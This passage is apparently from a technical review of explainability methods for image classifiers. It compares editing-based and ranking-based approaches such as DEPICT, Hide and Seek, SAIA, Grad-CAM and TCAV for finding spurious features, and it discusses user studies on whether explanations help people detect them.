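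Grad-CAM and LIME explain one image at a time, so Jabbour and colleagues had to convert the methods' maps into rankings. They turned each map into a binary mask and measured its overlap with each object's outline by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. Then they averaged the overlaps over the test set.

That conversion probably puts the maps at a disadvantage, because overlap depends on an object's size. If a Grad-CAM mask covers 40% of a picture, a television that fills 4% of the picture and lies entirely inside the mask has an overlap of $4/40 = 0.10$. A dining table that fills 30% and lies half inside has an overlap of $15/(40+30-15) = 0.27$. The table ranks higher even if the map was brightest on the television. The team's Grad-CAM masks included every area with a value above zero, so they didn't preserve where the map was brightest. A map also can't highlight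 a missing object, although a network may classify a room as not in a home because it has no couch.

The team tested three groups of classifiers. For the first, a program drew pictures containing any of six shapes (red, green and blue circles and rectangles), and each of 100 classifiers had its own random weights for the shapes. The other two groups used photographs from COCO and 15 concepts, such as people, beds and laptops. Fifteen classifiers learned to recognise a home or hotel from photographs selected so that one object perfectly predicted the label, with a different object for each classifier. Six more learned to recognise types of scene, such as workplaces, from all of the training photographs. These are the correlations with the true importance, where 1 is perfect agreement, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

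| Classifiers | DEPICT | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 0.92 (0.90 to 0.93) | 0.73 (0.68 to 0.76) | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) |
| Photographs, one object predicts the label | 0.73 (0.59 to 0.83) | 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.30) | −0.10 (−0.23 to 0.03) |
| Photographs, no selection | 0.35 (−0.05 to 0.66) | 0.27 (0.01 to 0.52) | 0.15 (−0.21 to 0.50) |

On the shapes, DEPICT did best, and LIME, which greys out patches, also did well. Both methods alter images, and both did much better than Grad-CAM, which doesn't. On photographs where one object predicted the label, LIME lost most of its accuracy but DEPICT didn't. One of these classifiers relied on people. Shuffling the people reduced its AUC to 0.54, while shuffling objects it didn't rely on left its AUC at 0.91 or higher.

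For the six ordinary scene classifiers, the intervals overlap too much to establish which method is best. The generator is probably part of the reason. The classifiers' AUC was 0.05 to 0.13 lower on generated pictures than on real ones, and only three of the six passed the check on generation. In the examples that Jabbour and colleagues plot, shuffling any single object lowered AUC by less than 0.1, so the generator's effect was about as large as the effects they were trying to measure.

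Shuffling the concept estimates inside the network performs the same calculation without a generator, so comparing the two rankings helps to locate the fault. The correlation between DEPICT's ranking and this one was 0.98 for the shapes, 0.90 for the selected photographs and 0.49 for the ordinary ones. The generated pictures therefore almost perfectly reproduced the effect of shuffling the estimates directly for shapes, but did so much less well for ordinary scenes.

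The bottleneck may also make DEPICT look better than it would be on ordinary classifiers. A bottleneck network reduces the picture to 15 numbers, so an odd texture can affect the output only by changing one of them, while an ordinary network has no such restriction. Jabbour and colleagues also tested DEPICT on three ordinary networks, again trained on photographs where one object predicted the label, and it ranked that object first each time. Nobody can check the rest of the ranking because those networks have no known weights.

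The team also used DEPICT to test for reliance on features that have no outline. They trained a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays selected so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis. The classifier's AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.53 when they shuffled sex in the text used to generate the images. But the shuffling also reduced another network's ability to detect lung opacities and lesions, by 0.08 and 0.07, so changes to the lungs in the images could account for some of the drop. The team had no concept outlines for ranking Grad-CAM or LIME maps, so this case shows that an editing method can cover more kinds of features but doesn't show that it is more accurate.

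### Hiding a concept in photographs

Generated scenes were DEPICT's weak point. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, start from real photographs and alter only part of each one. The investigator names a concept, such as "smiling". SigLIP, a network that compares images with text, retrieves the 50 photographs that best match it. The method then divides each photograph into square patches and hides those whose similarity to the concept exceeds

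$$\tau_c = \mu_c + 1.5\,\sigma_c$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the patch similarities. This selects about 7% of the patches.

The software tries seven ways of hiding a concept in a photograph, including blurring it, rotating its colours, and replacing it with black, white or random noise. It keeps the version whose difference from the original, in SigLIP's representation, best matches the concept. The concept's effect in one photograph is the fall in the class probability, $M(x) - M(\tilde x)$, where $M$ is the classifier, $x$ the photograph and $\tilde x$ the masked copy. For the overall ranking, the team divides the average effect by the standard deviation of the effects, which lowers the rank of concepts whose effects vary widely between photographs.

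They compared the method with TCAV, which ranks concepts by the direction of their effect inside the network, and with post-hoc concept bottleneck models (PCBMs). A PCBM is a simple model that imitates the classifier's predictions using a list of concepts, and its weights provide the ranking. The classifiers were a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, all designs from 2022 or earlier. Each learned to label celebrity faces as attractive or male and to recognise 20 classes in COCO photographs. There were 26 concepts to rank for each face label and 103 for each COCO class.

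The table gives rank correlations with the reference ranking, using the best of three PCBM versions in each case:

| Images | Classifier | Hide and Seek | TCAV | Best PCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ResNet-18 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Faces | Vision transformer | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Faces | ConvNeXt | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Everyday scenes | ResNet-18 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Everyday scenes | Vision transformer | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
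| Everyday scenes | ConvNeXt | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Hide and Seek, the method from Tokas and colleagues, does best in every row, but the reference ranking also comes from masking, so the two are calculated in nearly the same way. To build the reference, Tokas and colleagues took 100 images containing each concept, painted the concept black and averaged the fall in the class probability. They used existing outlines of features such as hair for faces, and outlines drawn by other networks for everyday scenes.

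### Why a masked reference favours a masking method

Such a reference could be misleading. Suppose a face classifier ignores glasses, lipstick, blond hair and necklaces, but black patches lower its output, especially near the middle of the face. Painting over the glasses lowers the output by 0.20, the lips by 0.12, the hair by 0.05 and the necklace by 0.01, so the reference would rank the concepts in that order. Hide and Seek would cover roughly the same places and produce the same ranking. Its correlation with the reference would be 1, although the classifier relies on none of the four concepts. TCAV doesn't mask anything, so it would avoid this error and get a lower score as a result.

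This artefact doesn't seem to explain all of the agreement. Jain and colleagues found that masks disturb a vision transformer much less than a convolutional network, even when the squares are black. If the disturbance were the main source of agreement, Hide and Seek's lead over TCAV should be smaller for the transformer, but on faces it is 0.29 for the transformer and 0.30 for the ResNet-18. Hide and Seek can also use a fill other than black, which should make its artefacts differ somewhat from the reference's.

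The reference's definition of importance also favours masking. Tokas and colleagues explain that TCAV and PCBMs measure how fast the output changes as the concept changes, whereas Hide and Seek measures only how much the output changes when the concept is removed. The reference also measures this total change, which is sensible for investigating spurious features because it is closer to reliance. But it means that TCAV could measure the rate of change perfectly and still get a low correlation.

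Hide and Seek also had an advantage in how its settings were chosen. The team compared four image-and-text networks by their agreement with this same reference, and recommended SigLIP because it did best on faces and nearly best on scenes. When they used CLIP instead and prepared the text the same way, the correlation for the ResNet-18 on faces was 0.24, lower than TCAV's 0.32, though the best CLIP setting reached 0.41. The method's accuracy therefore depends a good deal on the network that finds the concept.

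The two calculations are similar, mask the same concepts and test the same classifier, so it is surprising that their results correlated at only 0.26 to 0.34 on everyday scenes. The automatic outlines may partly explain this, since the boxes they started from overlapped with human-drawn boxes by only 0.67 on average in the team's calibration test. The two methods also differed in their choice of photographs, patches and fills. Tokas and colleagues don't report how well the reference agrees with a second version made with other images or another colour, so it is unclear how high a correlation any method could reach.

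Using other collections of faces for retrieval tests one part of the circularity. The average correlation for the ResNet-18 fell from 0.62 to 0.57 with one collection and 0.46 with another, still above TCAV's. Tight cropping, which often cut off necks and hair, may explain part of the larger fall. So the advantage over TCAV doesn't come from using the same dataset as the reference, but both rankings still come from masking.

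### A planted block as an independent check

Tokas and colleagues acknowledge the objection and answer it in an appendix with a planted feature. They added a solid block of colour, a different colour for each class, to a fraction $s$ of the training images, and trained a separate classifier for each value of $s$ from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They measured reliance on the block by comparing accuracy on clean images with accuracy on images carrying the block at the training rate:

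$$\Delta(s) = \text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{acc}_s$$

If a classifier is right on 60% of the clean images and 95% of the others, the gap is −0.35. As the gap grows, the classifier depends less on the real contents of the picture, so the average importance of the ordinary concepts should fall. These are the correlations between that average and the accuracy gap:

| Method | Faces | Everyday scenes |
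|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM, ResNet-18 version | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM, CLIP version | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM, SigLIP version | 0.66 | −0.63 |

The appendix describes these numbers inconsistently. In one passage they are correlations with clean accuracy over four values of $s$, but in the table's caption they are correlations with the accuracy gap over 11 values. The reported significance levels fit 11 values, since a correlation of 0.85 is significant at the reported level of 0.001 over 11 points but would not be significant over four.

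This test removes masking from the reference, because the accuracy gap comes from unmasked images. Hide and Seek is also the only method with a strong positive correlation on both kinds of image. But the test measures the average importance of all the concepts, whereas the objection was about their order. If three concepts have true importances of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, a method that reports 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 would pass because its average is right, even though its ranking is wrong.

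A method that measured only artefacts might also pass. A classifier that depends heavily on the block should respond less to everything else in the picture, including a black patch over somebody's mouth. As $s$ grows, masks would then disturb the classifier less, just as it uses real concepts less. Tokas and colleagues could have tested the method more directly by adding the block to the list of concepts and checking whether it rose to the top of the ranking. That result would also have been more relevant to anyone looking for spurious features.

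TCAV's poor result is also hard to interpret because its usual score doesn't measure the size of an effect, so the score doesn't have to fall as the ordinary concepts lose influence.

### Noise and saliency on the same photographs

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* used the same photographs for its noise test and its Grad-CAM maps, but it has no right answer to compare the results with. Its dataset, RIVAL10, contains about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The researchers gave each network a new last layer for these classes, and every network then reached at least 90% accuracy. They added the noise at seven strengths, ten times per strength, to each of about 5,000 test images.

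Some networks tolerate noise better than others wherever it falls, so the researchers adjusted for this. If $a_{fg}$ is accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), $a_{bg}$ is accuracy with noise on the background and $\bar a$ is the average of the two, relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest possible gap between two accuracies with that average. Accuracies of 0.90 with a noisy background and 0.70 with a noisy object give $0.20/0.40 = 0.5$. Accuracies of 0.60 and 0.40 have the same gap but give $0.20/1.00 = 0.2$. A high value means the network depends more on the object than on its background. But as the example shows, the value can also change just because noise lowers the network's accuracy more overall.

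The noise test and the maps largely singled out the same classes. Background noise was especially damaging for ships and birds, which had also stood out in the maps. The maps added detail by highlighting water around the ships and branches or feeders near the birds. The methods complement each other here because the noise test shows that the background matters and the maps suggest which part of it to investigate.

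The two measures gave different results for networks, which varied much more in foreground sensitivity than in how much their saliency maps overlapped with the object. Adversarially trained ResNets had by far the lowest sensitivity. Networks pretrained without class labels, by matching images with altered copies or with captions, also had low sensitivity.

Wang and colleagues and Neuhaus and colleagues both found that adversarially trained networks did worse than ordinary ones on unedited photographs, which supports the noise test here.

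The comparison between ResNets and transformers is less certain. Transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise grew stronger, and they also did well when the researchers painted the whole background grey. They may therefore rely less on backgrounds. But transformers also tolerate masks better than convolutional networks do, so part of the difference could come from how the models handle the grey paint rather than from the loss of the background.

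### An agent that uses both

An investigator can use both ranking and editing. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents SAIA, a program in which a language model investigates a classifier. SAIA can retrieve the 15 ImageNet photographs that the classifier scores highest, which is a ranking method. It can also generate pictures from text, edit existing pictures by written instruction, and run the classifier on the results. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, proposes features that the classifier might rely on, writes code to test them and revises its list.

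Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, such as "prefers teddy bears in educational settings", it tests it on new pictures. Another copy of the language model describes ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. An image generator draws the pictures, and the classifier scores them. If the two groups' scores aren't separated clearly enough, SAIA studies the exceptions and starts again. In the teddy bear example, high scores went with a child playing with the bear rather than with classrooms. Most runs stopped after two to four rounds.

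To test SAIA, Li and colleagues assembled 130 classifiers with 18 kinds of known reliance. The features include five colours, two materials, settings such as a kitchen or a beach, the state of an object, such as an open umbrella, and the sex or age of the person with it. Each classifier combines two existing networks, one that detects the object, such as a bird, and one that checks for the feature, such as a beach. The classifier returns the full detection score if both are present and a reduced score if the beach is missing. Some classifiers have an unlikely preference, such as ties worn by women, so that the agent can't succeed by guessing stereotypes.

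The right answer comes from this construction and needs no edits, but the main score does need them. Li and colleagues generated ten pictures that should score high according to the agent's description and ten that should score low, then calculated the fraction that scored as predicted. Seventeen correct predictions out of twenty, for example, would give 0.85. SAIA uses almost the same test to decide when to stop, which gives it an advantage over methods that don't.

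SAIA was compared with three alternatives. The first, modelled on the earlier system MILAN, describes what the highest-scoring photographs have in common and does no experiments, so it is purely a ranking method. The second, modelled on the agent MAIA, has the same tools as SAIA but doesn't test its conclusion and then start again. The third runs ten such agents and keeps the best answer. SAIA's score rose over successive rounds and ended above all three, for both strong and weak reliance. Its score was lower for the unlikely preferences but also improved with more rounds.

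Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which of two descriptions was closer to the true one, a test that doesn't depend on generated pictures. SAIA had a modest advantage on this test when reliance was strong. GPT-4 chose SAIA's description over a competitor's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% is chance.

None of these comparisons isolates the contribution of editing. SAIA's lead over the MAIA-style agent comes from its repeated checks, since both can generate and edit. Its lead over the MILAN-style method could come from the edits, the generated pictures, the repeated checks or the ability to run experiments at all. Li and colleagues didn't test SAIA without its editor or without its generator. Their closest test replaced half of the generator's instructions with blank text. SAIA noticed the problem in 80% of the affected trials and worked around it, sometimes by editing a real photograph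 instead. This shows that SAIA can recover from bad pictures, but it doesn't show how well SAIA would perform without generated ones.

Experiments of this kind can miss a feature when the classifier can rely on another instead. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues built ten more classifiers with two features each. Five needed both features, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach. SAIA identified both in four of these, and the MAIA-style agent in none. In the other five, either feature was enough, and SAIA identified both in only one. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stopped looking once it had found one. Removing one feature at a time also can't reveal either, because the other is still enough, as with the two identical tokens on one X-ray.

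They also checked five conclusions about two existing networks on real photographs. All five held in the same direction, but the size of the effect in generated pictures was a poor estimate of its size in real ones. YOLOv8, an object detector from 2023, gave pedestrians an average score of 0.54 with a crosswalk and 0.33 without one in generated pictures, compared with 0.49 and 0.07 in real photographs. For CLIP and wine glasses, the difference was 0.06 in generated pictures and 0.01 in real ones. The estimates from real photographs may also be inaccurate, since pedestrians on crosswalks could be closer to the camera or less hidden.

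### How the advantage changes with the images

DEPICT and Hide and Seek both agreed with their reference better than every alternative did. The table shows each one's margin over the best alternative. For DEPICT, that alternative was always LIME, which also alters images.

| Images | Editing method | Lead in correlation | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | DEPICT | 0.19 | The classifier's weights |
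| Photographs, one object predicts the label | DEPICT | 0.58 | The classifier's weights |
| Photographs, no selection | DEPICT | 0.08 | The classifier's weights |
| Faces | Hide and Seek | 0.13 to 0.30 | Masking |
| Everyday scenes | Hide and Seek | 0.04 to 0.15 | Masking |

The 0.58 lead is the best evidence for editing, because the reference involved no altered pictures and the confidence intervals are far apart. It comes from classifiers that each depended heavily on one object, which resembles reliance on a single strong spurious feature. When the classifiers could rely on many objects in varied photographs, the lead fell to 0.08, too small to distinguish from chance in that experiment. The strength of the reliance seems to matter as much as the kind of image. Moving from synthetic images to photographs doesn't explain the drop by itself, since DEPICT's lead over LIME was larger on the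 selected photographs than on the shapes.

Hide and Seek's lead is also smaller on everyday scenes than on faces, but every figure in its two rows depends on a masked reference, as does part of the lead. SAIA's main score similarly depends on generated pictures, although GPT-4's smaller preference for SAIA's descriptions does not. None of these experiments shows a clear advantage for editing on ordinary photographs and classifiers with no single dominant feature when the reference is independent of editing.

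## Which explanations help people find the spurious feature?

An explanation can closely match a computed reference and still be of little use to the person reading it. An investigator with correct heatmaps of the bus photographs still has to notice that they repeatedly highlight the corner with the sticker, work out which property of the sticker matters, and judge that property to be spurious.

A bad name can mislead people even when the method has found a feature that matters. Bender and colleagues used DiDAE on a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. An automatic tool had named two of the important components "bin" and "travelling", which both sound spurious. In the edited pictures, these components changed the body of the car, which is a core feature. Another component, "tracks", represented a central view down a receding track, not rails anywhere in the picture.

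Developers often grade saliency maps by deletion, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the class score falls. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) compared the deletion scores of six methods with how much their maps helped people predict a classifier's answers. Methods with better deletion scores were not more useful, and on the two tasks where maps helped at all, the least useful methods had some of the best scores. However, deletion may also be a poor measure of a map's accuracy, because it has the same weakness that Jain and colleagues found in masking.

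Researchers seldom test explanations on people. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 36 of those papers included any user evaluation, and about 7% tested competing methods against each other.

### Two invented animals with known biases

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations reveal more than looking at pictures alongside the classifier's answers. They had reason to take the simpler approach seriously, because users had discovered that Twitter's image-cropping program favoured white people over people of colour.

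Real photographs make such an experiment hard to control, because participants bring their own ideas about what a classifier should look for. In *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) mention an earlier study in which some participants began reasoning about horse-riding equipment. They therefore wrote a program that draws two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of four spine blocks and four leg blocks. One pair of legs is always extended. The core feature is the position of the other pair, which is further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy.

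Leg position runs from 0 to 1. Peekies go up to 0.52 and Stretchies start at 0.48, so leg position doesn't determine the class between those values. For the 2022 study, the researchers made Stretchies in this range more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour could help the classifier tell them apart. Outside this range, they made Peekies mostly cubic and Stretchies mostly round. Shape was random within the range, so it added nothing to what the legs already showed. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

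Because the program can redraw an animal with one property changed, the researchers could measure reliance without the artefacts of a photo editor:

| Property changed | Predictions that switched | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| Bending of the spine | 3.6% | 0.00 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.01 |

R² is the share of the variation in the score that a straight-line relationship with the property explains. It is near zero when a change in the property raises the score as often as it lowers it. Sixt and colleagues counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant.

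That division depends more on the direction of an attribute's effect than on its size. Bending the spine switched nearly as many predictions as changing the shape of the blocks, but not in a consistent direction. By the strict definition of reliance, the classifier also relied slightly on posture, so participants who called posture relevant were partly right.

### Three ways of showing the classifier's behaviour

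Each participant saw 50 images in one of three displays. The plain arrangement came from the 2021 study, where Schuessler and colleagues chose it after ten pilot studies. It sorts unaltered images into five columns, from those the classifier confidently calls one animal, through unsure cases, to those it confidently calls the other. A feature that is common in one outer column and rare in the other may matter to the classifier. The 2021 version had 30 rows. About half of its 30 participants noticed each planted bias, which left room for other explanations to do better. The 2022 version had ten rows because further pilots had shown that participants' attention was limited.

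The concept display found concepts automatically by splitting the activations at one layer of the network into ten components. The researchers kept the five that correlated most with the class score, and participants saw example images for each, with the matching regions highlighted. The correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34, so even someone who understood the display perfectly would have been able to explain little of the classifier's behaviour.

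The third display showed counterfactual images. The classifier was an invertible network, in which the calculation $\varphi$ that turns an image $x$ into internal numbers $z$ can also run backwards. The class score is a weighted sum of those numbers, $f(x) = w^T z + b$, so a counterfactual image takes one step and one reversal:

$$\tilde x = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

The step changes the score by $\alpha\, w^T w$. For example, if $w = (1, 2)$, then $w^T w$ is 5, so a step of $\alpha = 0.6$ raises the score by 3. Each row showed one animal redrawn at five scores. The same network classifies and draws the images, so associations learned by a second model can't affect them.

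### What people found and what they missed

Sixt and colleagues collected answers from 240 people with academic degrees, 80 for each display. The participants first watched training videos and passed comprehension tests, and they earned a bonus for every correct answer. The researchers then removed 48 people whose written reasons were copied and pasted or showed a serious misunderstanding. The remaining 192 had judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the classifier. The table gives the percentage who were right:

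| Property and correct answer | Plain arrangement | Counterfactual images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position, relevant | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour, relevant | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape, relevant | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background, irrelevant | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture, irrelevant | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

The plain arrangement easily beat the concepts. Its overall difference from the counterfactual images was not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

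With the plain arrangement, people missed the colour bias more often than any other, and 41% called colour irrelevant. The written answers suggest that this happened because many participants expected every image to fit a rule. One argued that colour could not matter because both animals came in both colours, and most people who reasoned this way missed the bias. Others wrote that Peekies were *more likely* to be blue, and thinking in terms of likelihood helped them handle the exceptions. It would probably help with photographs too, since few spurious features appear in every image of their class.

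Counterfactual images cut the share of participants who missed colour to 18%, but 21% called the background relevant, compared with 4% for the plain arrangement. Sixt and colleagues trained another network to measure each property and found that the background did shift along the rows, by 0.045 on average, while the animal's colour shifted by 0.440. Of the 21 participants who mentioned the background shift, 12 took it as evidence of relevance and 9 thought it too slight to matter. An artefact in an explanation can therefore mislead readers even if it has no effect on the classifier.

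The totals are similar, but the kinds of error differ. On average, people recognised the three relevant properties 91% of the time with counterfactual images and 79% with the plain arrangement. They also wrongly accepted irrelevant properties 25% of the time with counterfactual images and 17% with the plain arrangement. Some of the gain may therefore come from people being more willing to call any property relevant. An investigator might still accept more false leads in order to miss fewer relevant features, because a targeted edit can rule out a false lead, but nobody follows up a feature that everyone has missed.

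With concept explanations, participants did worse than chance. About 81% wrongly thought the background was relevant and 68% wrongly thought colour was not, so the explanations misled them rather than just leaving them unsure. Highlighting a region can't separate colour from shape when both belong to the same animal. One participant complained that every image had at least the entire animal highlighted, which didn't show whether the legs in particular mattered. These results come from one automatic method applied to one layer, and they don't extend to TCAV, where the user specifies the concept to test.

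The exact figures are uncertain for several reasons. The researchers removed 9 people from the plain arrangement, 18 from the counterfactual images and 21 from the concepts. If a confusing display led more people to give confused answers, removing them makes that display look better than it was. In a preliminary study, another 43 people saw the plain arrangement, and 74% were right about shape and 86% about the background, compared with 93% and 96% in the main study. The researchers also had not preregistered the comparisons of single properties.

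The questionnaire also helped participants by listing the five properties, so nobody had to think of colour unprompted. The training videos had already taught them which feature defines the animals. An investigator with an unfamiliar classifier and no such list would probably find less.

### Learning to predict a classifier of huskies and wolves

Colin and colleagues tested how well people understood a classifier by asking them to predict its outputs. The classifier, a 2014 design, had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, which was snow or grass. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new ones. Some participants also saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, because a map can reveal the classifier's output.

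Half of the predictions were wrong, so anyone who went by the animal would be right only about half the time. Colin and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by that of people who had seen no map, and combined the three rounds into a utility score. In the last round, for instance, Grad-CAM's ratio was $84.1/62.9 = 1.34$. The results for 242 people were as follows:

| Map shown while studying | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Utility |
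|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% | 1.00 |
| Map made without the classifier | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 0.95 |
| Input gradient | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 1.06 |
| Gradient times input | 65.8% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 1.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% | 1.15 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% | 1.20 |
| Occlusion (covering patches) | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% | 1.22 |
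| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 1.34 |

People were significantly better at finding the spurious feature with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad maps than with no map. A map made without the classifier, which marked only what was visually striking, didn't help, so the gains can't have come from people paying closer attention because they had a heatmap. Each person also saw only one kind of display, unlike in the original husky experiment.

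This result looks much better for saliency maps than that of the 200-person study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which SmoothGrad users who did not know about a planted feature did not reject a classifier that relied on it. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Participants in the husky study knew that they had to work out the classifier's rule, and they saw many of its mistakes. A husky in snow labelled "wolf", with the snow highlighted, makes the rule almost obvious. A classifier that relies on a useful spurious feature is usually right on ordinary validation images, so the investigator sees few such mistakes.

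The feature was also easy to recognise. A map only had to direct attention away from the animal, and the viewer could then see snow or grass without help, so a coarse Grad-CAM map is good enough.

The two studies also asked for different judgements. A participant could predict "wolf" from snow without deciding that snow was a bad reason. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether people would recommend the classifier. Such ratings may underestimate how many people noticed the feature, because in the pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people called a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

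Saliency maps were less helpful on harder images. When Colin and colleagues gave 240 people two families of leaves to tell apart, the best methods had a utility of 1.13. The input gradient was among the best here, although it had been one of the weakest for huskies. When 241 people saw photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which an ImageNet classifier often confused, no method was significantly better than showing no map.

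Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where to look but not what to look at. In support, they calculated how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked and found that maps helped less as the similarity increased. They compared only three pairs of classes, so other differences between the tasks could explain the pattern, but their suggestion does fit the sticker example.

### Describing the photographs on which a model fails

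Slice discovery methods search for groups of similar photographs on which a model makes many errors. A person then looks at each group and describes what the photographs share. A description such as "stop signs in snow" is meant to identify a real weakness in the model.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) checked whether such descriptions are true. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect objects in COCO photographs and ran two slice discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, on photographs of five kinds of object, such as giraffes and skis. Fifteen computer science students each described 12 groups of 20 photographs, giving 180 descriptions. For comparison, some groups were random selections of the model's errors.

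The researchers then gathered other photographs that fitted each description and measured the performance gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy on all photographs of the object} - \text{accuracy on those that fit the description}$$

They called a description correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. They found at least 15 test photographs each for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the group | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 | Correct descriptions |
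|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's groups were easier to describe than random errors, but about half of the descriptions were wrong.

Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. For the two methods together, 61% of all descriptions were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs. The way the methods choose photographs could explain this. Suppose a model detects 70% of giraffes, whether or not they stand behind a fence, and the collection has 100 photographs of giraffes behind fences. A method that looks for similar errors might build a group from 18 of the 30 failures and 2 of the 70 successes. The user sees 20 photographs with fences and an accuracy of 10%, and naturally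 concludes that fences cause the errors, although the model is just as accurate with fences as without them. Spuriosity Rankings avoids this problem because it sorts photographs by the feature rather than by the model's errors.

Noise may partly explain the lack of a relationship. An accuracy of 50% measured on 15 photographs has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so some descriptions will have fallen on the wrong side of the 20-point threshold.

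People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group. For the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three gave the same description in only 25% of cases, such as a group showing broccoli on pizza, and all three gave different descriptions in 30%. Johnson and colleagues point out that this disagreement could be useful to a team, which could collect several candidate explanations and test them all.

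Even a correct description wouldn't prove that the model relies on a spurious feature, since a fence might simply hide the giraffe.

### Studies of generated pictures since 2025

No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether counterfactual images from a diffusion model help people detect a spurious feature. The 2022 study used an invertible network to generate images of simple animals, and its results may not apply to realistic photographs with many small changes.

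*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent study. Its method searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion generate pictures that a classifier assigns to a chosen class. A language model then writes a report on what those pictures have in common. Because the pictures are new rather than edited photographs, they are not counterfactual images in the usual sense.

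Carnemolla and colleagues tested the reports on two classifiers trained to separate people in their twenties from people in their fifties. They trained one on balanced data and the other on data in which men were overrepresented among the young and women among the old. Participants rated the reports on both classifiers between 3.9 and 4.2 out of 5 on average. The researchers had told them about the biases in the data beforehand, so the ratings show that people found the reports clear and plausible given what they knew, but not how many would have discovered the bias from the reports alone. In another part of the study, 100 people judged whether the generated pictures resembled the regions highlighted in heatmaps, which doesn't measure detection either.

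Other recent work measures satisfaction or preference. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether the maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. High trust would be the wrong outcome if the classifier relied on a spurious feature. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) used loan applications instead of images. In its pilot study, the 20 participants preferred the explanation with the smallest change only 64% of the time.

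A person can act as the teacher in DiDAE's repair test, but Bender and colleagues evaluate the repaired classifier, not the person. For the freight cars, retraining on the "tracks" edits raised accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, averaged over groups with and without that view. This is useful evidence about the edits, but it doesn't show how often people would recognise the feature by themselves.

Realism is a poor substitute for testing whether an explanation helps people find the spurious feature. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that a crude picture that clearly reveals the feature is more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't. It also warns against always making the smallest possible change. If a face is already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", faint changes to unrelated pixels may be enough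 to switch the prediction, but a person would learn more from a definite change to the mouth.

Delaney and colleagues found that people also prefer definite changes. They asked people to alter misclassified digits and sketches to show another class. People made larger, meaningful changes that brought the picture closer to a typical member of the other class, rather than minimal edits. This suggests that bigger edits would be easier to understand, but copying human edits too closely could hide a spurious feature. For example, someone asked to turn a husky into a wolf would probably change the animal and leave the snow as it was.
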